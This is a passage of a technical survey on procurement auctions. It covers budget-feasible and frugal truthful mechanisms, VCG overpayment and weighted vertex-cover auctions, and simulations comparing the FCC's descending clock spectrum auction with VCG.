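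The ratio of 3.798 comes from a 2025 clock auction by Han and Lu. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the best truthful result so far, randomised or not. Singer's first mechanism for diminishing returns had a ratio of about 118. Private costs don't explain all of the remaining gap, because even with public costs, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio below about 1.58 when values have diminishing returns.

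Anagnostides and colleagues also study a buyer who collects no bids and instead announces that it will divide the budget among all participants in proportion to the value each adds to the group. In the run above, suppliers 1, 2 and 3 would join and share the 60, and supplier 4 would stay out because its arrival would lower the price to 0.75 per unit. Suppliers 1, 2 and 4 could also form a stable group, with supplier 3 staying out. In any stable group, the buyer obtains nearly half the benchmark if every cost is small relative to the budget. A randomised version guarantees a third of the benchmark without that condition, which is better than the best truthful auction. But suppliers have to guess who else will join, which they don't need to do in a truthful mechanism.

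The results are much weaker when one supplier owns many items. Anagnostides and colleagues show that if one supplier owns m items, any payment rule fixed without knowing its costs can fall short of the benchmark by a factor of order log m, because no rival's bid indicates a fair price. *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (2025) therefore uses a weaker benchmark. With diminishing returns, its mechanism guarantees 1/48 of that benchmark, minus a quarter of the highest value of any one supplier's items.

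### Welfare within a budget

A buyer who maximises value will pay 18 for something worth 20 as readily as 9 for something worth 30. Eden, Goldner and colleagues (2026), in *From Welfare to Utility*, look instead for mechanisms that maximise value minus cost within a budget. For additive values, they guarantee 1/(2 + √2), or about 29%, of the optimal welfare. No deterministic mechanism can guarantee more than 41%. The hard inputs described above don't apply because suppliers don't overlap when values are additive.

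Their mechanism ignores suppliers who cost more than they are worth, and finds the supplier who gives the highest welfare when hired alone. It hires only that supplier if the supplier's welfare exceeds 1/(1 + √2) of the fractional optimum of all the others, and otherwise uses the proportional-share set. In the run above, supplier 1 has a welfare of 30 − 9 = 21, while the others have 5, 4 and 2, which add up to 11. The mechanism therefore hires only supplier 1 and achieves 21 out of a possible 32, while the proportional-share set would have achieved 30. The fixed cut-off protects the buyer on the worst inputs, but here it reduces welfare by 9 compared with the proportional-share set.

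When the buyer's value has diminishing returns, Cui and colleagues guarantee 0.0877 times the value of the optimal allocation, minus that allocation's full cost and a small error. This guarantee is positive only if the optimal allocation is worth more than 11.4 times its cost. The mechanism never offers a supplier more than a third of the value that supplier would add, so in the four-task instance every supplier would refuse and the buyer would get nothing.

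In simulations of advertisers paying users of three large online networks to spread a message, the mechanism's welfare was 1.22 to 26.41 times that of the best rival mechanism. The rivals were not designed for a fixed budget, so the researchers cut their lists of winners short when the money ran out, which puts them at a disadvantage. The comparison also doesn't show how far any of the mechanisms is from the optimum.

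A buyer who wants to maximise value minus *payments* can't have a worst-case guarantee. Eden and colleagues prove this for one supplier, a purchase worth 1 and a budget of 1. If the cost is 0.9, a buyer who knew it would gain 0.1, and an offer of 0.95 secures half of that. If the cost is 0.99, the supplier refuses that offer and the buyer gains nothing. Drawing the offer at random doesn't help, because the possible gains of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on are endless, and the buyer would need at least some fixed probability of making a suitable offer for each. If the buyer knows the probability distribution of each supplier's cost, and the costs are independent, posted prices secure at least a fifth of what the best budget-feasible mechanism would earn on average.

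## Bounds on how much the buyer pays

VCG always selects the cheapest set of suppliers, but it can pay them several times what the work costs. Suppose a buyer needs a route across a network in which each link has a different owner. One route has five links that cost 1 each, and the only other route costs 10. Without any one of the five links, the buyer would have to take the other route, so each owner receives 10 minus the cost of the other four links, which is 6. The buyer pays 30 in total, six times the cost of the chosen route and three times the cost of the alternative.

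Together the five links save the buyer 5 compared with the other route, and VCG pays that whole saving to each of them. If the cheapest route P has k links and shares none of them with the next best route Q, the total payment is

c(P) + k·(c(Q) − c(P)).

### No truthful mechanism avoids this

In *Frugality in Path Auctions*, Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz used a counting argument to prove that every truthful mechanism sometimes overpays by at least half the amount this formula gives.

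Suppose both routes have five links, and consider the cost lists in which one link costs 6 and the other four cost 1 each, so that the route costs 10. Each route has five such lists, so there are 25 ways to pair a list for one route with a list for the other. The mechanism must reject one route in each pairing. These 25 rejections are spread over ten lists, so some list, say one for the second route, is rejected in at least three of its five pairings.

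If the second route keeps that list and every link on the first route costs 1, the first route still wins, because the only change from each of the three pairings is that one winning link bids less. Three links on the first route could therefore each have bid 6 and still won, so each must receive at least 6. The other two receive at least their cost of 1, so the buyer pays at least 20 for work that costs 5. If the mechanism picks one of several truthful rules at random, the same count gives an average payment of at least 17.50.

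### Choosing a benchmark

The *frugality ratio* of a mechanism is the largest value, over all possible bidder costs, of its total payment divided by a benchmark. If the benchmark were the true cost of the cheapest set, the ratio would be unbounded even with one task and two bidders, because the winner's cost can be close to zero while the payment, which is the other bidder's cost, stays the same.

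Archer and Tardos, who introduced the idea for routes, divided the payment by the cost of the cheapest route that shares no link with the winning one. In the example this gives 30/10 = 3. If the five links cost nothing, VCG would pay each of them 10, and the ratio would be 5, the number of links. Talwar extended the definition to any purchase in which only certain sets of suppliers can do the job, such as set cover.

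Their benchmark does not always exist. Suppose four towns are joined by free links A–B, B–C and C–D, and by links A–C and B–D that cost 1 each. The cheapest route from A to D uses the three free links, and VCG pays each of them 1. No supplier is indispensable, but every other route uses at least one of the three free links, so there is no disjoint route whose cost could be the denominator. The problem is worse for vertex cover, as *Frugality ratios and improved truthful mechanisms for vertex cover* points out. If each pair of three suppliers has a task that either of the two can do, every cover includes at least two of the three suppliers, so any two covers overlap.

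Karlin, Kempe and Tamir, in *Beyond VCG*, replaced the disjoint set with the bids one would expect if the buyer simply paid each winner its bid. The cheapest set S wins, the losers bid their true costs, and the winners' bids satisfy three conditions:

- No winner bids below its cost.
- S remains the cheapest set at these bids.
- No winner can bid more without the buyer switching to a set that excludes it.

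The benchmark is the lowest total that the winners can bid under these conditions. It only resembles an equilibrium, because a pay-as-bid auction may not have one when bids tie. The benchmark is 10 for the two routes at 5 and 10. For the four towns it is 1, with B–C bidding 1 and the other two links bidding 0, so VCG pays 3 times the benchmark. In the instance with suppliers P, Q, R, S and T, the bids of P and Q must add up to 13, the cost of R, S and T. VCG pays 14, or 1.08 times the benchmark.

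This benchmark is also flawed, because it is NP-hard to compute even for routes and can rise when the buyer gains a new alternative. *Frugality ratios and improved truthful mechanisms for vertex cover* therefore considers the *highest* total under the same conditions, which is the optimal value of a linear program. In the four towns, A–B and C–D can each bid 1 while B–C bids 0, so the benchmark becomes 2 and VCG's ratio falls to 1.5. A frugality ratio thus depends on the benchmark. The two benchmarks differ by a factor of at most 2 for routes, but they can differ by a factor of n − 2 for vertex cover with n suppliers.

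No truthful mechanism has a ratio below 1 against the higher benchmark. If the suppliers' true costs equal the benchmark bids, every feasible set costs at least the benchmark, so a mechanism that never leaves an honest supplier with a loss must pay at least that much. A mechanism can still pay less than the benchmark at some costs if it pays more at others.

VCG's ratio is 1 when the feasible sets come from a matroid, and Karlin and colleagues show that this happens in no other case. In the earlier example of three towns, VCG's total payment of 12 equals the benchmark.

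### Weighting the bids

VCG's frugality ratio for vertex cover can be as large as the largest number of tasks any one supplier can do. *Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers, Flows, and Cuts* (Kempe, Salek and Moore, 2009) lowers the ratio by giving each supplier a public weight. The buyer divides each bid by the bidder's weight, hires the cover with the lowest total of these scaled bids, and pays each winner its critical payment.

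The small instance, in which the suppliers form the line S–P–R–Q–T, shows where the weights come from. If any one supplier has a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 0, the benchmark is 1.

| Supplier with a cost of 1 | VCG pays | Weighted auction pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | 1 | 1.73 |
| P | 2 | 1.73 |
| R | 2 | 1.73 |
| Q | 2 | 1.73 |
| T | 1 | 1.73 |

When only R has a cost, VCG hires P and Q, and each could have bid up to 1. With weights of 1 for S and T, 1.73 for P and Q, and 2 for R, P and Q can each bid only 1.73/2 = 0.87 before the mechanism hires R instead. But P can bid up to 1.73 when S is the only seller with a cost. The weights raise the total payment where VCG pays little and lower it where VCG pays a lot, so that the total is the same whichever of the five sellers has the cost.

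In general, if v is the only supplier with a cost, each neighbour u (a supplier who shares a task with v) can ask for q(u)/q(v) times that cost, where q denotes the weights. Let ν(v) be the benchmark when v costs 1 and everyone else costs nothing. The ratio is the same number α for every v if

(1/ν(v)) · (sum of q(u) over v's neighbours) = α·q(v).

This is the equation for an eigenvector of the matrix whose row v has 1/ν(v) in the columns of v's neighbours and 0 elsewhere. The buyer uses the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue, whose entries are all positive. ν(v) is 1 if no two of v's neighbours share a task. It is larger if some do, because the buyer can then drop fewer neighbours when it hires v, and each has more room to raise its bid.

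Kempe and colleagues prove that no other costs give a ratio above α, and that no truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below α/2. They later raised this lower bound to α with Chen and colleagues, who wrote *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (2009), so the weighted auction is the best possible for every network. If one supplier shares a separate task with each of nine others, the ratio is 3 for the weighted auction and 9 for VCG.

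The guarantee covers only the worst case, and at the actual costs in the small instance the weighted auction pays more than VCG. It hires P and Q, as VCG does, but pays each 11.26, for a total of 22.52 instead of 14. The weights can also raise the social cost by a factor of up to the largest weight divided by the smallest. In the example with nine neighbours, the central supplier has a weight of 3, so the buyer hires it at a cost of 2.90 even if the nine others would cost 1 in total.

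### Routes, flows and cuts

The same auction works for routes once the buyer has removed some of the competition. The buyer finds the two routes that share no link and have the lowest total cost, and discards every other link. If two remaining links cannot lie on the same route, the buyer must buy at least one of them. Each such pair acts as a task with two bidders, so the purchase is a vertex cover problem.

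If the rival of the five-link route is a single link costing 10, that link competes with each of the five. Its weight is √5 and theirs is 1. Dividing costs by weights gives 5 for the long route and 10/√5 = 4.47 for the single link, so the buyer hires the single link and pays 5·√5 = 11.18. This is much less than the 30 the buyer would pay under VCG, but the work costs 10 instead of 5. If the five links cost 0.50 each, the buyer hires them and pays 12.36 in total, compared with 40 under VCG. Karlin and colleagues had already found this rule for two separate routes, where it multiplies each route's cost by the square root of its number of links. When both routes have the same number of links, the weights are equal and the auction is the same as VCG.

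A buyer who wants k separate routes, for example two so that one can serve as a backup, keeps the cheapest k + 1 separate routes and proceeds in the same way. A buyer who wants to block every route between two points keeps the cheapest set of links that includes at least two from every route. This pruning doesn't give suppliers a reason to lie, because if a surviving link lowers its bid, the surviving set becomes cheaper by the full amount and no other set by more, so the same links survive. Pruning raises the benchmark by a factor of at most k + 1 for routes and 2 for blocking, and the final ratios are within those factors of the best truthful mechanism's. The auction for routes is optimal against the higher benchmark.

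### Which steps are fast

The auctions for routes and for blocking run in polynomial time. For k routes, every ν(v) equals k, and finding the cheapest cover is a minimum-cost flow problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly.

For vertex cover in general, two steps are hard. Finding the cheapest cover for the weighted bids is NP-hard, though Kempe and colleagues expect that a monotone approximation algorithm could replace the exact one, losing a constant factor. Computing the numbers ν(v) is a more serious obstacle. With n suppliers, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate them within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε > 0, unless ZPP = NP. It is easy to compute them if every supplier has few neighbours, or if no three suppliers all share tasks with one another. Once the buyer has these numbers, computing the eigenvector is easy.

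*Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* treats every ν(v) as 1 because the true values are hard to compute. The mechanism's weights then take polynomial time to compute, and its frugality ratio is at most the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. However, that ratio may be far above the best possible when many neighbours share tasks.

Kempe and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time truthful mechanism for vertex cover can guarantee a frugality ratio within a constant factor of the best truthful mechanism's. The conjecture appears to be still open as of December 2026. A proof would have to assume something like P ≠ NP, because their auction would run in polynomial time if P = NP. It would show that requiring both truthfulness and polynomial running time makes the buyer pay more than either requirement alone.

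### Limiting cost and payment together

A low frugality ratio does not limit the social cost, but the primal-dual auction for vertex cover bounds both. It has a cost ratio of 2 and a frugality ratio of at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest number of tasks that any one supplier can perform.

A winner's payment is a sum of charges on its tasks, and the charge on a task never exceeds the bid of the task's other bidder. So a winner receives at most the sum of its neighbours' bids, and the buyer pays at most Δ times the sum of *all* suppliers' costs. That sum is at most twice the higher benchmark, so the buyer pays at most 2Δ times the benchmark. In the small instance, the sum is 25 and twice the benchmark is 26. *Frugality ratios and improved truthful mechanisms for vertex cover* extends the 2Δ bound to the lower benchmark and shows that for every Δ there are networks where no truthful mechanism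 has a ratio below Δ/2. The bound is therefore within a factor of 4 of the best possible on those networks, but not on all networks. For one supplier with nine neighbours, the bound is 18, while the weighted auction achieves a ratio of 3.

Minooei and Swamy gave the first truthful polynomial-time mechanisms that bound both quantities when firms own several nodes, building them from the threshold mechanisms described earlier. With the weights that give the cost ratio of 1 + λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, the thresholds add up to at most λ times the sum of all suppliers' costs.

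### What VCG pays on average

The examples with the highest ratios have one expensive supplier and many free ones. Janson and Sorkin (2013) show in *VCG Auction Mechanism Cost Expectations and Variances* that if costs are independent and each is uniformly distributed between 0 and some maximum, VCG's expected payment is at least twice the expected cost of the work.

A supplier wins if its cost is below a critical payment t, which the other suppliers' costs determine, and it then receives t. Its average cost when it wins is t/2, or less if t is above its maximum cost. Adding up over the suppliers gives the factor of 2. For matroids where all suppliers have the same maximum cost, the factor is exactly 2, because no critical payment exceeds that maximum. The factor is also at least 2 for any cost distribution whose density falls as the cost rises. It can be smaller if costs cluster near the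 top of their range. For example, it is 1.5 in a matroid where the density is proportional to the cost.

Karger and Nikolova, in *On the Expected VCG Overpayment in Large Networks*, measure the average over all pairs of points in a network, as the total of the winners' profits divided by the total cost of the routes. Suppose every link costs 1 and each pair of points has a direct link with probability p. If the network is dense enough, every pair also has at least two routes of two links. A pair with a direct link then has a route costing 1 and pays 2, since the next best route costs 2. A pair without one has several routes costing 2 and pays exactly 2. The average profit is p and the average cost is 2 − p, so the overpayment is

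p/(2 − p).

The overpayment is about 5% for p = 0.1 and 33% for p = 0.5. More links increase this percentage because they lower the cost of the work while the payment stays at 2. *On the expected payment of mechanisms for task allocation* likewise finds evidence that competition among routes typically does little to reduce what truthful mechanisms pay.

Real networks tend to have a few hubs with many links. In Karger and Nikolova's simulations of such networks, again with every link costing 1, the overpayment was about 49% with 100 points and 43% with 20,000. Earlier researchers had calculated 44% for a map of the internet, also assuming equal costs. These figures are far below the 500% of the opening example, but they are averages over all pairs of points, and payments on individual routes can still be very high.

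The results for random costs are less reliable. Karger and Nikolova report an overpayment of about 85% in networks with hubs and uniformly random costs. By Janson and Sorkin's theorem, the overpayment is at least 100% if the costs start from 0, so the 85% can only be right if the simulated costs had a minimum above 0. For networks where every pair of nodes has a direct link, Karger and Nikolova's simulations suggested that the overpayment grows without limit as the network grows, but Janson and Sorkin cite a proof that it approaches 100%.

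### Paying less when the cost distributions are known

A buyer who has some idea of the costs can reduce the payment by excluding suppliers before the auction. Suppose the five-link route costing 5 has two rivals, each a single link costing 10. VCG pays 30. If the buyer announces in advance that it won't use one of the five links, only the single links compete, and VCG pays 10. *True Costs of Cheap Labor Are Hard To Measure* shows that deleting links can reduce VCG's payment by a factor proportional to the size of the network, but that finding the best links to delete is NP-hard.

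Capping payments at the highest possible cost is simpler. If the buyer needs one of two separate routes of 100 links, and every link's cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the cheaper route costs about 48 on average and the other costs about 3.3 more. VCG pays each of the 100 links its cost plus that difference, so the buyer pays about 374 on average. No link can cost more than 1, so the buyer can limit each payment to 1 and still have every link accept. The expected payment then falls to about 97, exactly twice the expected cost. The split-award rule in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* also needs a cap, because it gives some of the work to even very expensive suppliers and its payments otherwise have no upper limit.

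Elkind and colleagues found the payment rule with the lowest expected total for routes. It generalises the single-item virtual cost, c + F(c)/f(c), with F the cost's distribution function and f its density. Let x(c) be a supplier's chance of winning with cost c. By the integral formula, its average payment is c·x(c) plus the integral of x from c upwards. When we average over c, the integral counts x(t) once for every cost below t, that is, with weight F(t). The supplier's expected payment is therefore

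∫ (c + F(c)/f(c)) · x(c) · f(c) dc,

which is the average virtual cost of the work it wins. So the buyer pays least, on average, by always choosing the route with the lowest total virtual cost. This rule is monotone if each virtual cost rises with the true cost, and the buyer pays critical payments as usual. It assumes that the costs are independent.

If all costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and the same maximum, virtual costs are twice the true costs, so the buyer picks the cheapest route and the optimal auction is VCG with capped payments. Other distributions can change the choice of route. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the virtual cost is c + e^c − 1, which is 2.7 for a cost of 1 and 22 for a cost of 3. A single unusually high bid can therefore make a whole route lose, which keeps each link's critical payment low. With two routes of n links each, the average overpayment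 per link grows at most in proportion to log n, compared with √n under VCG. The buyer achieves this by sometimes hiring the more expensive route.

### From approximate cost to approximate payment

Minimising total virtual cost is the same covering problem as minimising total cost, so it is just as hard for set cover. But a monotone approximation algorithm with ratio ρ can take virtual costs as its input, and the total virtual cost of its winners is then at most ρ times the minimum. The expected payment is therefore at most ρ times that of the best truthful mechanism, even one with unlimited computing time. For single-minded suppliers with independent costs, this gives a ratio of 2 for vertex cover with the primal-dual algorithm and H(d) for set cover with the greedy algorithm, where d is the size of the largest bundle. The ratio carries over to payments because a buyer's virtual costs, unlike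 a seller's virtual values, are never negative.

Virtual costs don't solve the problem when suppliers' costs are correlated. If fuel prices affect all the hauliers' costs, the buyer can learn about each haulier's cost from its rivals' bids, and a good mechanism should use that information to set prices. Crémer and McLean showed that, under certain conditions, the buyer can bring the expected payment down to the expected cost. But suppliers then sometimes lose money, and honest bidding is optimal only if everyone knows the exact distribution of costs.

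For correlated costs, Minooei and Swamy rule out such losses. They list every possible combination of costs with its probability, then write a linear program whose variables are the payments and the probability of each allocation. The constraints ensure that, for every combination of rivals' costs on the list, honesty is a seller's best strategy and is profitable on average over the mechanism's random choices. Honesty remains optimal even if the listed probabilities are wrong.

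To solve this program exactly, the buyer needs an exact algorithm for minimising cost. For single-minded suppliers, the buyer can instead solve the easier program that allows fractional allocations, then turn its solution into a lottery over integral allocations, as in the facility location mechanism. This multiplies the expected payment by at most ρ if the algorithm used to build the lottery always finds an allocation that costs at most ρ times the fractional optimum. The primal-dual and greedy algorithms both do, so the ratios remain 2 for vertex cover and logarithmic for set cover.

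The running time is polynomial in the length of the list. The list has ten entries if fuel prices can take ten values and determine everyone's costs, but more than a million if twenty hauliers each have two possible costs that vary separately.

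## Simulations of the reverse auction for US television spectrum

In 2016 and 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, paid about $10.1 billion for television stations' broadcast rights in a reverse auction. Simulations of this auction measure how far a fast truthful mechanism falls short of VCG on realistic inputs, which worst-case ratios can't show.

The upper television channels had become more valuable for mobile internet than for broadcasting. But a mobile network needs the same frequencies over a wide area, so any one station could have held out for a very high price. A 2012 Act of Congress prevented this by guaranteeing each station an interference-free channel, though not necessarily the one it had (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017, *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*). The FCC could therefore move a station that refused to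 sell, as long as it bought out enough others to make room. It paid 175 broadcasters, moved the remaining stations into fewer channels, and sold licences for the cleared spectrum to mobile companies for $19.8 billion.

### A covering problem with a hard feasibility check

The suppliers are stations, and a station's cost is what its broadcast rights are worth to its owner. If only one channel were left, each pair of interfering stations would be a task that either station could do by going off the air. The line S–P–R–Q–T would then be five stations, each interfering with its neighbours. With several channels left, a task is any group of stations that can't all fit into them, and the buyer must buy at least one station from each group.

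These groups are too numerous to list, since there were 2,990 US and Canadian stations and more than a million constraints, most of which barred two nearby stations from using the same or adjacent channels. Even checking whether a given set of stations fits into the channels is NP-hard, whereas in ordinary set cover the buyer can easily check whether the chosen bundles include every task. With only same-channel constraints, the check is a graph colouring problem in which stations are the vertices, channels are the colours, and two stations that would interfere cannot share a colour.

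The FCC's experiments showed that it couldn't find the optimal allocation in a reasonable time, and approximate VCG prices would have had errors many times the value of a typical station. The FCC used a descending clock auction instead.

### How the auction runs

Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues describe the auction's rules in *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives* (2024). In the simplest version, a station either sells or stays on the air in UHF, the main television band.

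1. The buyer lowers a base price that starts at $900. Each round, the price falls by 5% of its current level or by $9, whichever is more. A station's offer is the base price times its *score*, a number fixed before the auction, which is at most one million.
2. Each station still bidding says whether it accepts its new offer or wants to leave.
3. The software takes the stations one at a time and checks whether each could fit into the channels alongside all the stations that have already left. If it can't, the software ignores its reply and *freezes* its offer at the last price it accepted.
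4. If the station does fit, its reply counts. A station that accepts stays in at the lower price. A station that refuses leaves for good, keeps broadcasting and receives nothing.

The auction ends when every station has either left or been frozen. The frozen stations go off the air and are paid the prices at which they were frozen. With these price cuts, the auction takes at most 52 rounds.

The checker had about a minute for each question. If it ran out of time, the software treated the answer as "doesn't fit" and froze the station. The buyer could therefore purchase a station it didn't need, but the remaining stations always fit.

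In the instance with P, Q, R, S and T, suppose the buyer offers every supplier the same price per task and lowers it as the auction proceeds. P, Q and R are then each offered twice as much as S or T.

| Price per task | Who leaves | Who is frozen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| just below 4 | S and T | P at 8, for task a; Q at 8, for task d |
| just below 2.50 | R | nobody |

The buyer hires P and Q at the optimal social cost of 12 and pays 16, compared with 14 under VCG and 18 under greedy set cover. If the checker had timed out on R when the price per task was 3, the buyer would also have bought R for 6, raising the social cost to 17 and the payment to 22.

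The scores can change who wins. If every supplier received the same offer regardless of its bundle's size, P and Q would leave at 6, and R, S and T would win at 6 each. The social cost would be 13 and the total payment 18.

### Why honesty is obvious

An honest supplier accepts every offer that covers its cost and leaves at the first one that doesn't. It never makes a loss, because it can always leave first. A supplier can deviate from this in two ways:

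- It can leave while its offer still covers its cost. It then earns nothing.
- It can stay after its offer has fallen below its cost. Offers never rise, so it either sells at a loss or leaves later with nothing.

The best possible result of either deviation is zero, which is also the worst possible result of honesty. The economist Shengwu Li calls a strategy with this property *obviously dominant*. Milgrom and Segal (2020) prove in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* that honesty is obviously dominant in every descending clock auction with single-minded suppliers. A supplier only needs to know that its offer can't rise and that it may leave whenever the offer falls, so it doesn't have to understand the scores or trust the software.

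A sealed-bid VCG auction is harder for bidders to understand. A supplier who overbids might earn a large profit, and one who bids honestly might earn nothing. To see that honesty is still better, the supplier must understand the payment formula and compare both bids against the same rival bids. Milgrom and Segal wanted hundreds of small broadcasters to take part, and most were unlikely to hire expensive consultants.

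Collusion is limited for the same reason. If a group of suppliers agrees to deviate, the first member to deviate can't gain, so no agreement makes every member strictly better off. VCG lacks this protection, since if P and Q both bid 5 instead of 6, it pays each of them 13 − 5 = 8 instead of 7.

The protection does not hold if suppliers can pay each other. In the clock auction, S could leave at a price of 5 instead of 4, which would freeze P's price at 10. S loses nothing by leaving early and could ask P for a share of the extra 2.

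### Rejecting the worst bids or accepting the best

With honest bidders, a clock auction is a *greedy rejection* algorithm that repeatedly discards the least attractive bid the buyer can do without. Greedy set cover instead accepts the most attractive bid first. In the small instance, it starts with R and ends up with a social cost of 13. Greedy rejection starts by discarding S and T, the most expensive bids per task, and finds the optimum.

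Greedy acceptance with critical payments is truthful, but it is easier for a group to manipulate. Suppose one supplier can do two tasks for 10, and two specialists can each do one of them for 6. If all bid honestly, greedy acceptance hires the first supplier, whose price per task is 5, and pays it 12. If both specialists bid 4, they win instead. Each receives 10, because without that specialist the buyer would have hired the other one and then needed the first supplier for the remaining task. Each specialist makes a profit of 4, and the buyer pays 20 instead of 12.

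This plan fails in a clock auction with a falling price per task, because the large supplier leaves only when the price falls below 5, and the specialists would then receive about 5 for work that costs them 6.

Winners in a clock auction also reveal less. The buyer learns that P's cost is at most 8 but not that it is 6. If the total payment exceeds the budget, the buyer can keep cutting prices without giving anyone a reason to lie. A clock auction by Cui and colleagues guarantees about 1/19 of the best value achievable within the budget when the buyer's value has diminishing returns but can fall if it hires too many suppliers. The best earlier deterministic guarantee was 1/64.

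### What a clock auction can't do

A clock auction can match VCG when the suppliers are *substitutes*, meaning that a rise in one supplier's cost never makes another winner lose. In the earlier example of three towns, a single falling price drives out the firm that asks 6, and the other two are paid 6 each, as under VCG. Milgrom and Segal prove that no clock auction always finds the optimum when suppliers aren't substitutes.

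P and Q aren't substitutes. If Q's cost rose to 7.50, P and Q would cost 13.50 together, and the optimum would be R, S and T at 13. P would then lose even though its own cost hadn't changed. The clock auction would still freeze P and Q at 8 each when S and T left, so it would hire them at a social cost of 13.50.

The loss can be much larger than that. Suppose one supplier can do all nine tasks, and nine specialists can each do a different one. The buyer must hire either the generalist or all nine specialists, so VCG only has to compare two totals. Even so, no deterministic clock auction can guarantee an approximation ratio below 3 here.

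Until a bidder leaves, the prices follow a path that the buyer fixed in advance. If the generalist's cost is just above 9, it leaves when its price reaches 9, and the buyer must hire all nine specialists, whose costs may be as high as their current prices. A ratio below 3 requires these prices to add up to less than 27, so at least one specialist's price is below 3. If that specialist's cost had been 3, it would already have left, and the buyer would have had to hire the generalist, possibly at a cost of 9. If the other eight specialists cost nothing, the optimum is 3, so the ratio is 3.

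Always offering the generalist three times as much as each specialist achieves the ratio of 3. Offering a uniform price per task would mean offering the generalist nine times as much, and the ratio would be 9. With k tasks instead of nine, the same argument gives a limit of √k. More computing power doesn't reduce the loss, which comes from having to drop a supplier before knowing how cheap the others are.

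The known general bounds are about selling auctions, where prices rise and the seller serves the bidders who remain. Zhang, in *Clock Auctions*, summarised them in 2025:

- Without any information about bidders' values, a deterministic clock auction can guarantee a fraction of the optimal welfare of order 1/log n for n bidders, and none can do better.
- With randomisation, or with known value distributions, the loss falls to a factor of order log log k. Here k is the number of largest groups that the seller can serve together.
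- Even with known distributions, the loss factor can be at least 29/27, so a clock auction sometimes misses about 7% of the optimal welfare. Nobody knows whether a constant factor is always achievable.

Zhang proves that a constant factor is achievable if the seller must choose one of several independent groups, and the members of each group have independent values from the same distribution. Zhang also shows that finding the best clock auction for given distributions is NP-complete, even if the seller only chooses between one bidder and a group of others, as in the nine-task example. This difficulty is separate from that of checking feasibility in the television auction. None of these results bounds the social cost of a procurement auction, so the performance of the FCC's design has to be evaluated by simulation.

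### Comparing the clock auction with VCG

For each simulated auction, the researchers drew a random value for every station from a model by Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues. The model estimates what a station is worth as a business, based on its cash flow, and what its licence and tower are worth on their own, then takes the larger figure. The estimates come from past station sales, advertising revenue and station features. A set of draws, one for each station, is called a *value profile*. In the simulations, each station has its own owner and bids its true value.

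VCG was impossible to compute for the whole country, even with several days of computing time. The simulations therefore covered only stations near New York City, one of the densest parts of the network. The researchers started with the city's UHF stations and added every UHF station within two interference links of them. In Milgrom and Segal's version, this gave 202 stations, worth $13.3 billion in total, with 70,384 constraints. Each station interfered with 46 others on average. The simulated buyer cleared 21 channels, the FCC's first target.

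In five simulations, the stations that the clock auction bought were worth 0.8% to 10% more than the cheapest sufficient set, with an average of 5%. Its payments were 14% to 30% lower than VCG's, with an average of 24%. A VCG run took more than 90 days of processor time on average, whereas a clock auction took about an hour and a half. A nationwide clock auction took about six hours.

*Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* reports results for 20 value profiles on a similar set of 218 stations. The averages were almost the same, with a social cost 4.8% above the optimum and payments 24% below VCG's.

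These percentages measure extra social cost. As with welfare ratios, the loss would be a smaller share of the value of the stations still on the air.

The saving on payments seems to come from the scores. The FCC set a station's score in proportion to

√(interference × population),

where the first factor measures how many conflicts the station has and the second is the number of people it reaches. The interference term works like the higher offer to the generalist in the nine-task example, because buying a station with many conflicts makes more room. The population term lowers the offers to stations with small audiences, which are probably willing to sell for less. This is a rough version of virtual costs, which also make it harder for suppliers with low expected costs to earn large profits.

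Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum*, simulated the New York auction on five value profiles, both with scores and without them, so that every station had the same offer. With scores, the buyer paid on average 69% of what it paid without them. The social cost was about 5% above the optimum without scores, and the scores raised it by about another 2%. If the auction with scores pays 76% of the VCG total, one without scores would pay about 110% of it, which suggests that equal offers would have cost the buyer more than VCG. This calculation is rough because it combines averages from different runs.

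Milgrom and Segal also give a theoretical reason to expect moderate payments. The prices in a clock auction are equilibrium bids in a pay-as-bid auction that selects winners by the same rule. How moderate the payments are still depends on that rule. In the small instance, P and Q receive 16, although R, S and T would have cost 13, because the clock's rule would still choose P and Q if they bid 8 each.

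### The nationwide simulations

The 2024 study simulates the whole country and tests the main choices in the FCC's design. It covers 1,813 US stations that could sell and 793 Canadian stations that could only move. It usually simulates each version of the auction with 50 value profiles. Since nobody can compute the optimum at this scale, the study compares clock auctions only with one another.

Newman and colleagues built a second value model from the real bids, which the FCC released two years after the auction. A station that accepted one offer and refused the next revealed a range for its value. Most of these ranges were wide, so the researchers fitted a distribution of values per viewer and multiplied random draws from it by each station's population.

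At the FCC's opening prices, an average of 1,416 UHF stations would have taken part under the older model and 877 under the new one, while 930 actually did. The older model therefore seems to put station values too low relative to the opening prices, and every comparison with VCG described above relies on it.

The table shows how three design choices changed the result. Each row compares the FCC's design, run for a single stage at the final target of 14 channels, with a version that differs only in the choice listed in the first column. A figure of 1.23 means 23% more.

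| Difference | Payments, older model | Social cost, older model | Payments, bid-based model | Social cost, bid-based model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No use of the VHF bands | 1.23 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| Four stages instead of one | 1.50 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| The same score for every station | almost 1.5 | about 1.25 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The FCC let a UHF station accept a smaller payment and move to one of two less desirable bands, together called VHF. It also bought some VHF stations to make room. This complicated the rules, because a station had several options in each round. In the simulations, including the VHF bands lowered both the payments and the social cost. The saving depends on how much a VHF channel is worth to a UHF station. The simulations set this at about two thirds of the station's UHF value for the better band and one third for the other. With other plausible fractions,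 the saving on payments varied between 14% and 26%.

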